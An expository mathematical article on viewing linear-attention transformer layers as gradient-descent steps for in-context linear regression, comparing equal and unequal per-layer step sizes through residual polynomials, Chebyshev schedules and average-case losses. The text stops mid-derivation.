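# Layers as Gradient Steps: Depth, Loop Count and Per-Layer Step Sizes in Transformers

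## How can one transformer layer carry out one step of gradient descent?

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates the vectors using information from the others in the sequence. Language models are transformers, and they are capable of in-context learning, which means that their predictions on a new case improve when the prompt contains a few worked examples of the task. The model's weights don't change during this process, so its layers must somehow turn the examples into a rule as they process the prompt.

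One account treats the layers as steps of an optimization algorithm. Gradient descent, the standard way to fit a model to data, starts from a poor guess and improves it by repeated small corrections. If each layer made one such correction, the depth of the network would be the number of corrections, and each layer's weights would have to contain a number that sets the size of its correction. A short algebraic derivation shows that this account is exact for one simplified kind of transformer on one simple task.

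### The task, the algorithm and the layer

The task is in-context linear regression. A prompt consists of $n$ examples, each a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers together with a single number $y_i = w_\star \cdot x_i$, followed by a query vector $x_q$ without its answer. The hidden vector $w_\star$ changes with every prompt, so the answer $w_\star \cdot x_q$ has to come from the examples. The usual measure of how badly a guess $w$ fits them is the squared-error loss

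$$R(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 .$$

The differences $y_i - w\cdot x_i$ are the residuals, each answer minus the current prediction for it. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla R(w) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w\cdot x_i)\,x_i = \hat\Sigma\,(w-w_\star), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top ,$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent begins at $w_0 = 0$ and moves against the gradient:

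$$w_\ell = w_{\ell-1} - \eta_\ell \nabla R(w_{\ell-1}).$$

$\eta_\ell$ is the step size, and the list $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_L$ is the step-size schedule, which is constant if all its entries are equal and varying otherwise. A more general version replaces $\eta_\ell$ with a matrix $A_\ell$, called the preconditioner, which can give different directions different step sizes. Plain gradient descent is the case $A_\ell = \eta_\ell I$.

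Subtracting $w_\star$ from both sides of the update gives the error after step $\ell$ as $w_\ell - w_\star = (I - \eta_\ell\hat\Sigma)(w_{\ell-1} - w_\star)$. Along an eigenvector of $\hat\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta_\ell\lambda$, so $L$ steps multiply it by $\prod_\ell (1-\eta_\ell\lambda)$, which is called the residual polynomial. A step size of $1/\lambda$ removes the error in that direction in one step, while a step size above $2/\lambda$ makes it grow. Each step uses the same step size in every direction. When the condition number $\kappa$, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance divided by the smallest, is large, a step size that is safe for the largest eigenvalue hardly reduces the error along the smallest. With a fixed step size, gradient descent takes on the order of $\kappa$ iterations. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) conclude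 in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* that a transformer working this way needs on the order of $\kappa$ layers.

The layer in question is self-attention. For every pair of positions in the sequence it computes a score, the product of a "key" vector from one position and a "query" vector from the other, and it then adds to each position a sum of "value" vectors weighted by those scores. Ordinary transformers first pass the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention leaves the softmax out, so that each layer's update is a polynomial in its input. In the notation of Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, with the layers numbered from 1,

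$$Z_\ell = Z_{\ell-1} + \frac1n\, P_\ell\, Z_{\ell-1} M \left(Z_{\ell-1}^\top Q_\ell\, Z_{\ell-1}\right).$$

$Z$ is a matrix with one column per position. $Q_\ell$ is the product of the key and query weights, and $P_\ell$ contains the value weights. The mask $M$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each of the $n$ examples and a zero for the query, so the query column receives contributions from the examples but makes none.

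A stacked, or untied, transformer has $L$ such layers with separate weights $P_1, Q_1, \dots, P_L, Q_L$. A looped, or tied, transformer applies a single pair $P, Q$ $L$ times, so $L is the loop count. If layers are gradient steps, a stacked model can have a different step size at each step, while a looped model has to use the same one every time.

### The construction

Put each example in its own column, with the vector on top and the answer underneath, and put a zero where the query's answer should be:

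$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_n & x_q \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_n & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Now choose the weights

$$P_\ell = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q_\ell = -\begin{bmatrix} A_\ell & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix},$$

where the upper-left blocks are $d\times d$ and $A_\ell$ is symmetric. Take the first layer and work from the inside of the formula outwards. The product $Z^\top Q Z$ is a table of scores, and its entry for columns $i$ and $j$ is $-x_i^\top A\, x_j$; the answers play no part in it, because the last row and column of $Q$ are zero. The factor $PZ$ deletes the $x$ rows and keeps the $y$ row, so nothing the layer adds can alter the $x$ rows. The mask then drops the query's own entry from the sum. What remains is a change to the bottom row alone:

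$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i^\top A\, x_j .$$

The sum, which looks like a similarity-weighted vote of the examples, has $x_j$ as a common factor. The remaining factor, $\frac1n A\sum_i y_i x_i$, equals $-A\nabla R(0)$, which is $w_1$. So the layer replaces $y_j$ with $y_j - w_1\cdot x_j$. This subtracts the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step from the answer, although the vector $w_1$ never appears in the activations.

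von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who gave the first one-layer construction of this type, explain why the trick works. Changing the weights from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$ and keeping the targets $y_i$ gives the same squared error as keeping $W$ and changing the targets to $y_i - \Delta W x_i$. A network whose weights are fixed can therefore do gradient descent by editing its data.

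The same thing happens at every later layer, and induction proves it. The claim is that after $\ell$ layers the $x$ rows are unchanged, the $y$ row contains the residual $y_j - w_\ell\cdot x_j$ in the column of each example $j$, and the query column contains $-w_\ell\cdot x_q$. At $\ell = 0$ this is true because $w_0=0$. Suppose that it is true after $\ell-1$ layers. Layer $\ell$ leaves the $x$ rows alone, for the reason already given, and turns the entry for example $j$ into

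$$\left(y_j - w_{\ell-1}\cdot x_j\right) - \left[\frac1n A_\ell\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w_{\ell-1}\cdot x_i)\,x_i\right]\cdot x_j .$$

The square bracket is $-A_\ell\nabla R(w_{\ell-1})$, the change preconditioned gradient descent makes to $w$ at step $\ell$, so the whole expression equals $y_j - w_\ell\cdot x_j$. The query column follows the same rule with 0 in place of $y_j$, which gives $-w_\ell\cdot x_q$. After $L$ layers, flipping the sign of the bottom-right entry gives $w_L\cdot x_q$, the prediction of a linear model after $L$ steps. Ahn and colleagues state this as a lemma for stacked layers with arbitrary $A_\ell$, and Gatmiry and colleagues use the same argument with one shared $A$ for the looped model.

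The mask keeps the query out of the sum. This makes no difference in the first layer, because the query's bottom entry is zero. From the second layer on, an unmasked query would enter the sum with the value $-w\cdot x_q$, which is the residual of an example whose answer is 0, so the layers would fit one false data point along with the $n$ true ones.

### Two examples, two layers

Let $d=2$ and $n=2$, with hidden vector $w_\star=(1,2)$. The examples are $x_1=(2,0)$ with $y_1=2$ and $x_2=(0,1)$ with $y_2=2$. The query is $x_q=(1,1)$, whose correct answer is 3. The covariance is $\hat\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, so the condition number is 4. Both layers have step size 0.4, so $A_1=A_2=0.4\,I$. Multiplying by the factor $1/n$ gives every term in the sum a coefficient of 0.2.

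The inner products are $x_1\cdot x_1=4$, $x_2\cdot x_2=1$, $x_1\cdot x_2=0$, $x_1\cdot x_q=2$ and $x_2\cdot x_q=1$. In the first layer, the entry for example 1 goes from 2 to $2-0.2(2\cdot4)=0.4$, the entry for example 2 from 2 to $2-0.2(2\cdot1)=1.6$, and the query entry from 0 to $-0.2(2\cdot2+2\cdot1)=-1.2$. The second layer repeats the calculation with the new entries, so the entry for example 1 becomes $0.4-0.2(0.4\cdot4)=0.08$, the entry for example 2 becomes $1.6-0.2(1.6\cdot1)=1.28$, and the query entry becomes $-1.2-0.2(0.4\cdot2+1.6\cdot1)=-1.68$.

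| After layer | $y$ row, example 1 | $y$ row, example 2 | $y$ row, query | Equivalent $w_\ell$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.2 | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.28 | −1.68 | (0.96, 0.72) | 1.68 |

Ordinary gradient descent gives the same vectors. At $w_0=0$ the gradient is $-(2,1)$, so a step of size 0.4 gives $w_1=(0.8,0.4)$. At $w_1$ the gradient is $-(0.4,0.8)$, so the next step adds $(0.16,0.32)$. Each layer multiplies the error in the first coordinate by $1-0.4\cdot2=0.2$ and the error in the second by $1-0.4\cdot0.5=0.8$, so after two layers 4% of the first error and 64% of the second remain. Almost all of the remaining gap between 1.68 and 3 comes from the second coordinate, which converges much more slowly.

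With the preconditioner $A_1=\hat\Sigma^{-1}=\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,2)$, the first layer alone would reach $(1,2)$ and give the exact answer. But $A_1$ is part of the weights, which are fixed once training ends, while $\hat\Sigma$ differs from prompt to prompt. A trained layer can therefore match only the typical covariance of its training prompts.

### Where the step size sits

If the corner entry of $P$ is $p$ instead of 1 and the block in $Q$ is $-q\,I$, the update depends only on the product $pq$, so the step size is $\eta=pq$. The example above comes out the same with $p=1$ and $q=0.4$, with $p=0.4$ and $q=1$, or with $p=-2$ and $q=-0.2$. Ahn and colleagues set $p=1$ and leave the scale in $A$; von Oswald and colleagues put it in the projection matrix that follows the values. To compare a trained layer with their construction, von Oswald and colleagues first fix how the scale is split.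 They average the diagonal of the trained key-query product, divide that product by the average, and multiply the value-projection product by the same average. The bottom-right entry of the value-projection product then acts as the step size.

The step size also depends on the number of examples if the layer lacks the explicit factor $1/n$ in the formula above, as a generic linear attention layer may. Such a layer must have learned $pq=\eta/n$ to take steps of size $\eta$ on prompts of $n$ examples, and the same weights take a step twice as large on a prompt twice as long.

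The step size and the preconditioner also cannot be cleanly separated, because any matrix $A$ can be written as a number times another matrix, and the choice of number is a convention (the average diagonal entry is a common one). The "step size of layer $\ell$" is unambiguous only when $A$ is a multiple of the identity. Even then, the effect of a given $\eta$ depends on whether the loss includes a factor of ½ and on the scale of the inputs, since doubling every $x_i$ quadruples the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$. Step sizes from different papers are therefore comparable only as products $\eta\lambda$.

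### What training finds in one layer

A hand-built set of weights proves that a layer can carry out a gradient step, but not that training produces such weights. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random noiseless regression prompts, each with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using a step size tuned by line search over 10,000 tasks. The trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss. On 10,000 validation tasks, their predictions nearly coincided, as did the linear functions they implied for each prompt. The weights also matched, in that averaging the trained and constructed weights after the scale correction gave a layer with the same loss.

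The test on unfamiliar data is perhaps the most persuasive evidence. On inputs larger than the training range of −1 to 1, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse by the same amount, as expected when a step size tuned for one input scale is applied to a larger one.

Ahn and colleagues supplied the theory. For inputs from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ and a hidden vector with independent standard normal entries, they proved that the lowest possible training loss for one linear attention layer belongs to one step of preconditioned gradient descent, up to the rescaling of $P$ against $Q$. The best preconditioner has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, and in the direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ its value is

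$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

As $n$ grows, this tends to $1/\lambda_i$, so $A$ tends to $\Sigma^{-1}$. With few examples, the second term in the denominator makes the step smaller, especially in directions where the inputs vary little. For example, with $n=20$ and eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, the optimal value in the directions with eigenvalue 1 is about 0.82, compared with 1 for the inverse covariance. In the direction with eigenvalue 0.0625, it is about 4.3 instead of 16.

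When $\Sigma=I$, the preconditioner reduces to a single step size, $\eta=n/(n+d+1)$. After one step, the error is $(I-\eta\hat\Sigma)w_\star$ up to sign. Its squared length, averaged over prompts, is proportional to $1-2\eta+\eta^2\left(1+\frac{d+1}{n}\right)$, because the average of $\hat\Sigma$ is $I$ and the average of $\hat\Sigma^2$ is $\left(1+\frac{d+1}{n}\right)I$. Minimizing this over $\eta$ gives the formula for the step size. With $d=5$ and $n=20$, the best step size is 20/26, about 0.77, and one step removes about 77% of the expected squared error. The best step size is below 1 because a covariance estimated from 20 examples fluctuates, and a full-sized step would overshoot on prompts where the estimate is large.

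A result about the lowest loss does not guarantee that training reaches it, but Ahn and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett independently proved in 2023 that training converges to the same optimum.

This is less surprising than it first appears, because a single linear attention layer has very little freedom in this setting. Expanding its output at the query gives two groups of terms, those that change sign when $w_\star$ does and those that do not. The correct answer changes sign with $w_\star$, and $-w_\star$ is as likely as $w_\star$, so the second group can only add error. The terms in the first group always combine into $\frac1n\left(\sum_i y_i x_i\right)^\top B\,x_q$ for some matrix $B$, which is one preconditioned gradient step from zero. Training a one-layer model therefore selects the preconditioner, and with it the step size, but does not select gradient descent over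 some other algorithm.

The fit is looser for ordinary transformers, a less constrained architecture with softmax attention and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) in every layer. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) construct a gradient step on a single example for these models from nine elementary operations, such as moving an entry or multiplying two blocks, each of which takes up to one layer. They also trained such models of varying depth on regression prompts. The one-layer models came closer to a single gradient step than to any other textbook method they tried, but were "not well-approximated in an absolute sense". Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and from eight layers on they matched exact least squares. The poor one-layer fit may be partly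 due to the step sizes used for comparison, which were preset at 0.01 and 0.02, whereas von Oswald and colleagues tuned theirs.

Some departures from linear attention are better understood. Ahn and colleagues studied attention in which a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, replaces the softmax. Assuming that the last row of $Q$ is zero, they showed that the best single layer for inputs with covariance $I$ again has a multiple of the identity in $Q$, with a different constant. This layer discards every score of one sign, so it no longer takes a literal gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues found that softmax attention still agreed with their construction after small changes to the architecture, though less closely than linear attention did. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes kernel gradient descent, which replaces the inner product $x_i\cdot x_j$ with a similarity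 function.

The construction also needs $x_i$ and $y_i$ in the same column, whereas a text prompt would present them one after the other. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on alternating $x$ and $y$ columns and found that it matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring column just before the loss dropped, which suggests that this layer was copying each $y$ into the same column as its $x$. Training failed when the first layer was linear and succeeded with softmax. So even in a favourable case, the number of layers can exceed the number of steps. On regression prompts, however, multi-layer linear models generally outperform the same number of plain gradient steps, because each layer can also transform the $x$ rows to improve the conditioning for later layers. Von Oswald and colleagues named this variant GD++.

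### A version for reinforcement learning

A transformer layer can also carry out a step of an iterative method that is not quite gradient descent. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) studied temporal-difference learning, which predicts the discounted sum of future rewards from a given state. It moves the estimate for each state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It is a "semi-gradient" method because it ignores how the next state's estimate depends on the weights. In their construction, each column contains the features of a state, the discounted features of the next state and the reward. Each linear attention layer makes one update over the whole prompt, with the step size in a matrix $C_\ell=\alpha_\ell I$. They then trained a three-layer model with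 tied weights on 4,000 random tasks, and the learned weights closely matched the construction up to scale. This did not happen when the transition probabilities or the features stayed the same across tasks.

### What a construction leaves open

All of these models were trained on the same kind of prompt they were tested on, whereas language models are trained on text, with an objective that does not involve regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object on this basis in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. They argue that proofs and experiments offered as evidence that some transformer weights implement gradient descent on a given task give little support to the claim that any model pretrained on natural data does so on any well-defined task.

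They back the argument with measurements on real models, including one of sparsity. At the width of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, and the actual matrices are far less sparse. But dense weights do not rule the algorithm out, because rotating the coordinates in which a network represents its vectors fills in the zeros without changing what the network computes. The observation that the construction's scale factor $\eta/n$ depends on the number of examples is harder to dismiss, since a language model has to handle prompts of any length.

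The test of order is stronger still, because full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples from a news-classification dataset in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied with the order in a way that those of the same model fine-tuned by gradient descent did not. This rules out the exact equivalence but not a related one, because language models mask attention so that each position draws only on earlier ones, and the construction above would also become sensitive to order under such a mask. Their remaining experiments found that in-context predictions differ from those of LLaMa-7B after fine-tuning all or part of its weights, across datasets and numbers of examples. But fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, whereas the construction performs gradient descent on a small linear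 model that exists only implicitly in the activations, so these differences are only weak evidence against the construction.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis. Two years later, *Learning without training* (2025) still called implicit gradient descent a "prominent hypothesis" and noted that the studies of standard transformers had mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs.

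## For a fixed number of layers, are equal or unequal step sizes better?

A stacked model can copy a looped one by making its step sizes equal, so letting them vary across layers can never raise the lowest achievable loss. How much it lowers that loss depends on the eigenvalues of the prompt covariance and on how close the labels are to linear. For in-context linear regression, the comparison reduces to a problem about polynomials, much of which can be solved exactly. The solutions describe the best possible step sizes, which training may not find.

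### The error as a polynomial

In terms of the residual polynomial $p$ from the previous section, the error after $L$ steps from $w_0=0$ is

$$w_L-w_\star=-p(\hat\Sigma)\,w_\star,\qquad p(\lambda)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}(1-\eta_\ell\lambda).$$

The polynomial equals 1 at $\lambda=0$ and has a root at $1/\eta_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. The error disappears at an eigenvalue equal to one of these roots. Choosing $L$ step sizes therefore means choosing $L$ roots, and equal step sizes put all the roots at the same point.

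For two layers the product expands to

$$p(\lambda)=1-(\eta_1+\eta_2)\lambda+\eta_1\eta_2\lambda^2 .$$

The step sizes enter only through their sum and product, which don't change when the two layers swap places. Order doesn't matter for any $L$, because the factors $I-\eta_\ell\hat\Sigma$ are all functions of the same matrix and therefore commute. Agarwal, Goel and Zhang (2021), in *Acceleration via Fractal Learning Rate Schedules*, make this observation for gradient descent on any quadratic loss. So all $L!$ orderings of $L$ different step sizes in a stacked model give the same final output. This holds only for scalar step sizes, because the factors $I-A_\ell\hat\Sigma$ of preconditioned steps do not generally commute.

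Two unequal steps can recover $w_\star$ exactly on the two-example prompt from the previous section, where $\hat\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ and $w_\star=(1,2)$. Two steps of 0.4 gave a prediction of 1.68, while the correct answer was 3. Steps of 0.5 and 2 are the reciprocals of the two eigenvalues, so they put a root on each and reach $w_\star$ in either order. With the small step first, $w$ moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,\,0.5)$ and then to $(1,2)$, and the prediction goes from 1.5 to 3. With the large step first, $w$ moves to $(4,2)$ and then to $(1,2)$, so the prediction overshoots to 6 before returning to 3. Repeating one step size puts every root at the same value, so a looped model of this kind cannot recover $w_\star$ exactly on this prompt at any loop count.

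The example overstates the advantage of unequal steps, because it fits them to the eigenvalues of a single prompt. A trained model uses the same weights for all prompts, so its step sizes have to work over a range or distribution of eigenvalues.

### The worst case over a known range

Suppose first that the eigenvalues can lie anywhere between 1 and 9, and that we want to minimize the largest remaining error. With two equal steps, the largest error occurs at an end of the range, so the best step size makes the errors at both ends equal. This requires $1-\eta=9\eta-1$, which gives $\eta=0.2$. Each layer then leaves 0.8 of the error at both ends, and two layers leave 0.64. Both roots are at $\lambda=5$, so the error in the middle of the range is far smaller than it needs to be.

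Chebyshev steps move the roots of the residual polynomial apart, to $5-2\sqrt2$ and $5+2\sqrt2$, which gives step sizes of about 0.460 and 0.128. The polynomial then equals $8/17$, about 0.47, at $\lambda=1$, falls to $-8/17$ at $\lambda=5$ and returns to $8/17$ at $\lambda=9$. Its absolute value is larger in the middle of the range than with equal steps but smaller at the ends, and the maximum drops from 0.64 to 0.47.

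No other pair of steps can beat this. If some polynomial $q$ of degree two with $q(0)=1$ stayed strictly below $8/17$ in absolute value over the range, then $p-q$ would be positive at 1, negative at 5 and positive at 9. It would have two roots between 1 and 9, plus a third at 0, where both polynomials equal 1, but a nonzero polynomial of degree at most two cannot have three roots. The same argument works for any $L$, since the best polynomial reaches its maximum absolute value $L+1$ times with alternating signs.

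For eigenvalues between $m$ and $M$ the Chebyshev steps are

$$\eta_k=\left[\frac{M+m}{2}-\frac{M-m}{2}\cos\frac{(2k-1)\pi}{2L}\right]^{-1},\qquad k=1,\dots,L.$$

Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, prove that these steps minimize the largest value of $|p|$ over the range. At $L=1$ the formula reduces to the best constant step, $2/(M+m)$. In their example with seven steps and a range from 1 to 9, the formula gives step sizes from about 0.11 to 0.91, while the best constant step is 0.2.

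With condition number $\kappa=M/m$, the largest remaining error after $L$ layers is

$$\left(\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}\right)^{L}\ \text{for equal steps,}\qquad \frac{2\rho^{L}}{1+\rho^{2L}}\ \text{for Chebyshev steps,}\qquad \rho=\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}.$$

When $\kappa$ is large, these behave like $e^{-2L/\kappa}$ and $2e^{-2L/\sqrt\kappa}$. Chebyshev steps replace the condition number by its square root, which is the gain that optimization methods usually get from momentum, a term that carries over part of the previous update. Momentum needs a memory of that update, whereas Chebyshev steps need only different numbers in different layers. For the range from 1 to 9 the gap opens quickly:

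| Layers | Largest error left, equal steps | Largest error left, Chebyshev steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.008 |

The gain comes from steps that would be harmful on their own. At $\lambda=9$, any step above $2/9$, about 0.22, increases the error. The Chebyshev step of 0.460 multiplies the error by $-3.14$, but the other step multiplies it by $-0.15$, so together they reduce it. Agarwal and colleagues show that for large $\kappa$, close to half of the Chebyshev steps exceed this limit. They contrast the schedule with line search, which at every step picks the size that lowers the loss most. From an unfavourable starting point, line search still needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa$, even though it can use the current gradient to choose each step size and a fixed schedule cannot.

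### Where order does matter

Because some Chebyshev steps amplify the error and others cancel the amplification, the order determines how large the error gets in between. Four Chebyshev steps for the range from 1 to 9 have sizes 0.767, 0.288, 0.153 and 0.115. In the direction with eigenvalue 9, an initial error of 1 develops as follows:

| Order of the steps | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
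|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | −5.90 | 9.40 | −3.56 | 0.12 |
| Smallest first | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Fractal | −5.90 | 0.21 | −0.33 | 0.12 |

Taking the smallest steps first can amplify rounding errors, although this order looks ideal in exact arithmetic. The two largest steps come last, and they multiply a rounding error that enters after layer 2 by 9.4. In the fractal order, the remaining layers shrink every such error in this direction. Taking the largest steps first also shrinks late errors, but it produces larger intermediate values, which can grow exponentially in long schedules.

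The fractal order comes from 1971 work by Lebedev and Finogenov on numerical error. It applies when $L$ is a power of two, and each ordering is built from the one half as long. With the steps numbered from largest to smallest, two steps go in the order 1, 2. The order for $2T$ steps places $2T+1-a$ after each number $a$ in the order for $T$ steps. Four steps then go in the order 1, 4, 2, 3, and eight in the order 1, 8, 4, 5, 2, 7, 3, 6, so that a small step follows each large one soon enough to limit the damage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the disturbance at each step has size at most $\varepsilon$, the total effect on any iterate is at most of order $\kappa^{1.73}\varepsilon$, however long the schedule is. *Near Optimal Pure Stepsize Adaptation Acceleration for Gradient Descent on Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) uses the reverse of this order, with the largest step last, on losses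 that are not quadratic.

In the attention construction, the intermediate errors appear as the size of the residuals in the $y$ row. Two models that use the same step sizes in a different order can therefore have very different activations in their middle layers and different sensitivity to rounding, even though their losses are equal in exact arithmetic.

### The average case with as many examples as dimensions

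Chebyshev steps require a lower bound on the eigenvalues. Random prompts with $n=d$ have no useful bound, because the smallest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$ approaches zero as the dimension grows. Since $p(0)=1$ for any step sizes, the worst-case error then can't be used to compare schedules. The average error is more relevant anyway, because the training loss is an average over prompts.

Let the inputs be standard Gaussian vectors, let $w_\star$ point in a random direction and let the labels contain no noise. On a fresh query, the expected squared prediction error equals the expected squared length of $w_L-w_\star$. Divided by its value before the first layer, it is

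$$\mathcal L=\int p(\lambda)^2\,d\mu(\lambda),$$

where $\mu$ is the average distribution of the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$. Pedregosa and Scieur (2020), in *Average-case Acceleration Through Spectral Density Estimation*, prove this identity for random quadratic problems in general. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, $\mu$ is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which depends only on the ratio $r=d/n$. For $r=1$ its density is $\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{(4-\lambda)/\lambda}$ between 0 and 4, and the averages of $\lambda,\lambda^2,\lambda^3,\lambda^4$ are 1, 2, 5 and 14.

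These four numbers settle the two-layer case. For equal steps the loss is the average of $(1-\eta\lambda)^4$:

$$\mathcal L=1-4\eta+12\eta^2-20\eta^3+14\eta^4 .$$

Its minimum is at $\eta=\tfrac12$, where $\mathcal L=0.375$. For unequal steps, let $s$ be their sum and $q$ their product. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=1-2s+2s^2+4q-10sq+14q^2 .$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $s=\tfrac43$ and $q=\tfrac13$, so the step sizes are 1 and $\tfrac13$ and the loss is $\tfrac13$. This loss is a ninth lower than with equal steps, but the advantage appears only after the second layer. After one layer, the loss is 0.5 with equal steps, while with unequal steps it is 0.556 if the small step comes first and still 1 if the large step does.

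The substitution $\lambda=2+2\cos\varphi$ gives the answer for every $L$, because it turns the eigenvalue distribution into $\frac1\pi(1-\cos\varphi)\,d\varphi$ for $\varphi$ between 0 and $\pi$.

Take equal steps first. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\eta$ has to vanish, so the average of $\lambda(1-\eta\lambda)^{2L-1}$ must be zero. The factor $\lambda$ turns the density into $\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\lambda(4-\lambda)}$, a semicircle that is symmetric about $\lambda=2$. At $\eta=\tfrac12$ the other factor is antisymmetric about the same point, and the average vanishes. The loss is convex in $\eta$, so the best constant step is $\tfrac12$ at every depth. With that step $1-\eta\lambda=-\cos\varphi$, and

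$$\mathcal L_{\text{equal}}=\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi\cos^{2L}\varphi\,(1-\cos\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac{1}{4^L}\binom{2L}{L}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi L}} .$$

For unequal steps, any competing polynomial of degree $L$ with value 1 at zero differs from $p$ by $\lambda$ times some polynomial $g$ of degree at most $L-1$. If $p$ is the best choice, adding a small multiple of $\lambda g$ cannot help, so $\int p\,g\,\lambda\,d\mu=0$ for every such $g$. The best residual polynomial is therefore the orthogonal polynomial for the weight $\lambda\,d\mu$, as Pedregosa and Scieur show for any eigenvalue distribution. For a semicircular weight, the orthogonal polynomials are the Chebyshev polynomials of the second kind (the worst-case steps come from the first kind). Scaled to equal 1 at $\lambda=0$, they are

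$$p(\lambda)=(-1)^L\,\frac{\sin\big((L+1)\varphi\big)}{(L+1)\sin\varphi} .$$

The roots lie at $\varphi=k\pi/(L+1)$, and their reciprocals are the step sizes:

$$\eta_k=\frac{1}{4\cos^2\!\left(\frac{k\pi}{2L+2}\right)},\qquad k=1,\dots,L .$$

In the loss, the term with $\cos\varphi$ cancels by symmetry. The rest is a standard integral, $\int_0^\pi \sin^2((L+1)\varphi)/\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=(L+1)\pi$, so

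$$\mathcal L_{\text{unequal}}=\frac{1}{L+1} .$$

| Layers | Loss, best equal steps | Loss, best unequal steps | Smallest and largest unequal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.33, 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.273 | 0.200 | 0.28, 2.62 |
| 8 | 0.196 | 0.111 | 0.26, 8.29 |

Unequal step sizes are better. The difference is modest at two layers, but it grows with depth because the loss falls like $1/\sqrt L$ with equal steps and like $1/L$ with unequal ones. A model with equal steps needs 26 layers to match eight layers with unequal steps. However, the largest unequal step grows roughly as $(L+1)^2/\pi^2$. At eight layers, this step multiplies the error at the top of the spectrum by about $-32$, so the order of the layers matters here too. The formulas hold for a fixed $L$ as the dimension $d$ grows, and become unreliable once $L$ is comparable to $d$.

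A theorem from numerical linear algebra provides an independent check. Paquette and Trogdon (2020), in *Universality for the conjugate gradient and MINRES algorithms on sample covariance matrices*, analyse MINRES, a method for solving linear systems that picks the best polynomial afresh for every matrix. After $L$ iterations on a large random covariance matrix with $r\le1$, the squared residual tends to

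$$r^L\,\frac{1-r}{1-r^{L+1}},$$

which becomes $1/(L+1)$ at $r=1$. A fixed schedule therefore does as well, in the limit of large dimension, as a method that could adapt to each prompt. The theorem does not need Gaussian inputs. It requires independent entries with the right mean and variance and bounded higher moments.

### Does order-invariance justify a single step size?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, simplify the search for the best step sizes using their Proposition 4.2, which states that reordering the step sizes leaves the final weights unchanged. They infer that all steps contribute equally and that using one common step size "does not incur any loss of generality".

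The proposition is correct, but the inference does not follow from it. Order-invariance means that the schedules $(1,\tfrac13)$ and $(\tfrac13,1)$ have the same output, but it implies nothing about a schedule with two equal steps. In the example with $n=d$, the unequal steps give a loss of 0.333. Replacing both with their average, $\tfrac23$, raises the loss to 0.506, and the best equal steps give 0.375.

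The inference would be valid if the loss were also convex in the step sizes taken together. One could then average a schedule over all its permutations, which makes every step equal, without raising the loss. But the loss is not convex in this sense. Take any schedule of $L\ge2$ equal steps and split two of them into $\eta+\varepsilon$ and $\eta-\varepsilon$. The product of their factors changes from $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)^2-\varepsilon^2\lambda^2$, and for small $\varepsilon$ the loss changes by approximately

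$$-2\varepsilon^2\int\lambda^2(1-\eta\lambda)^{2L-2}\,d\mu(\lambda).$$

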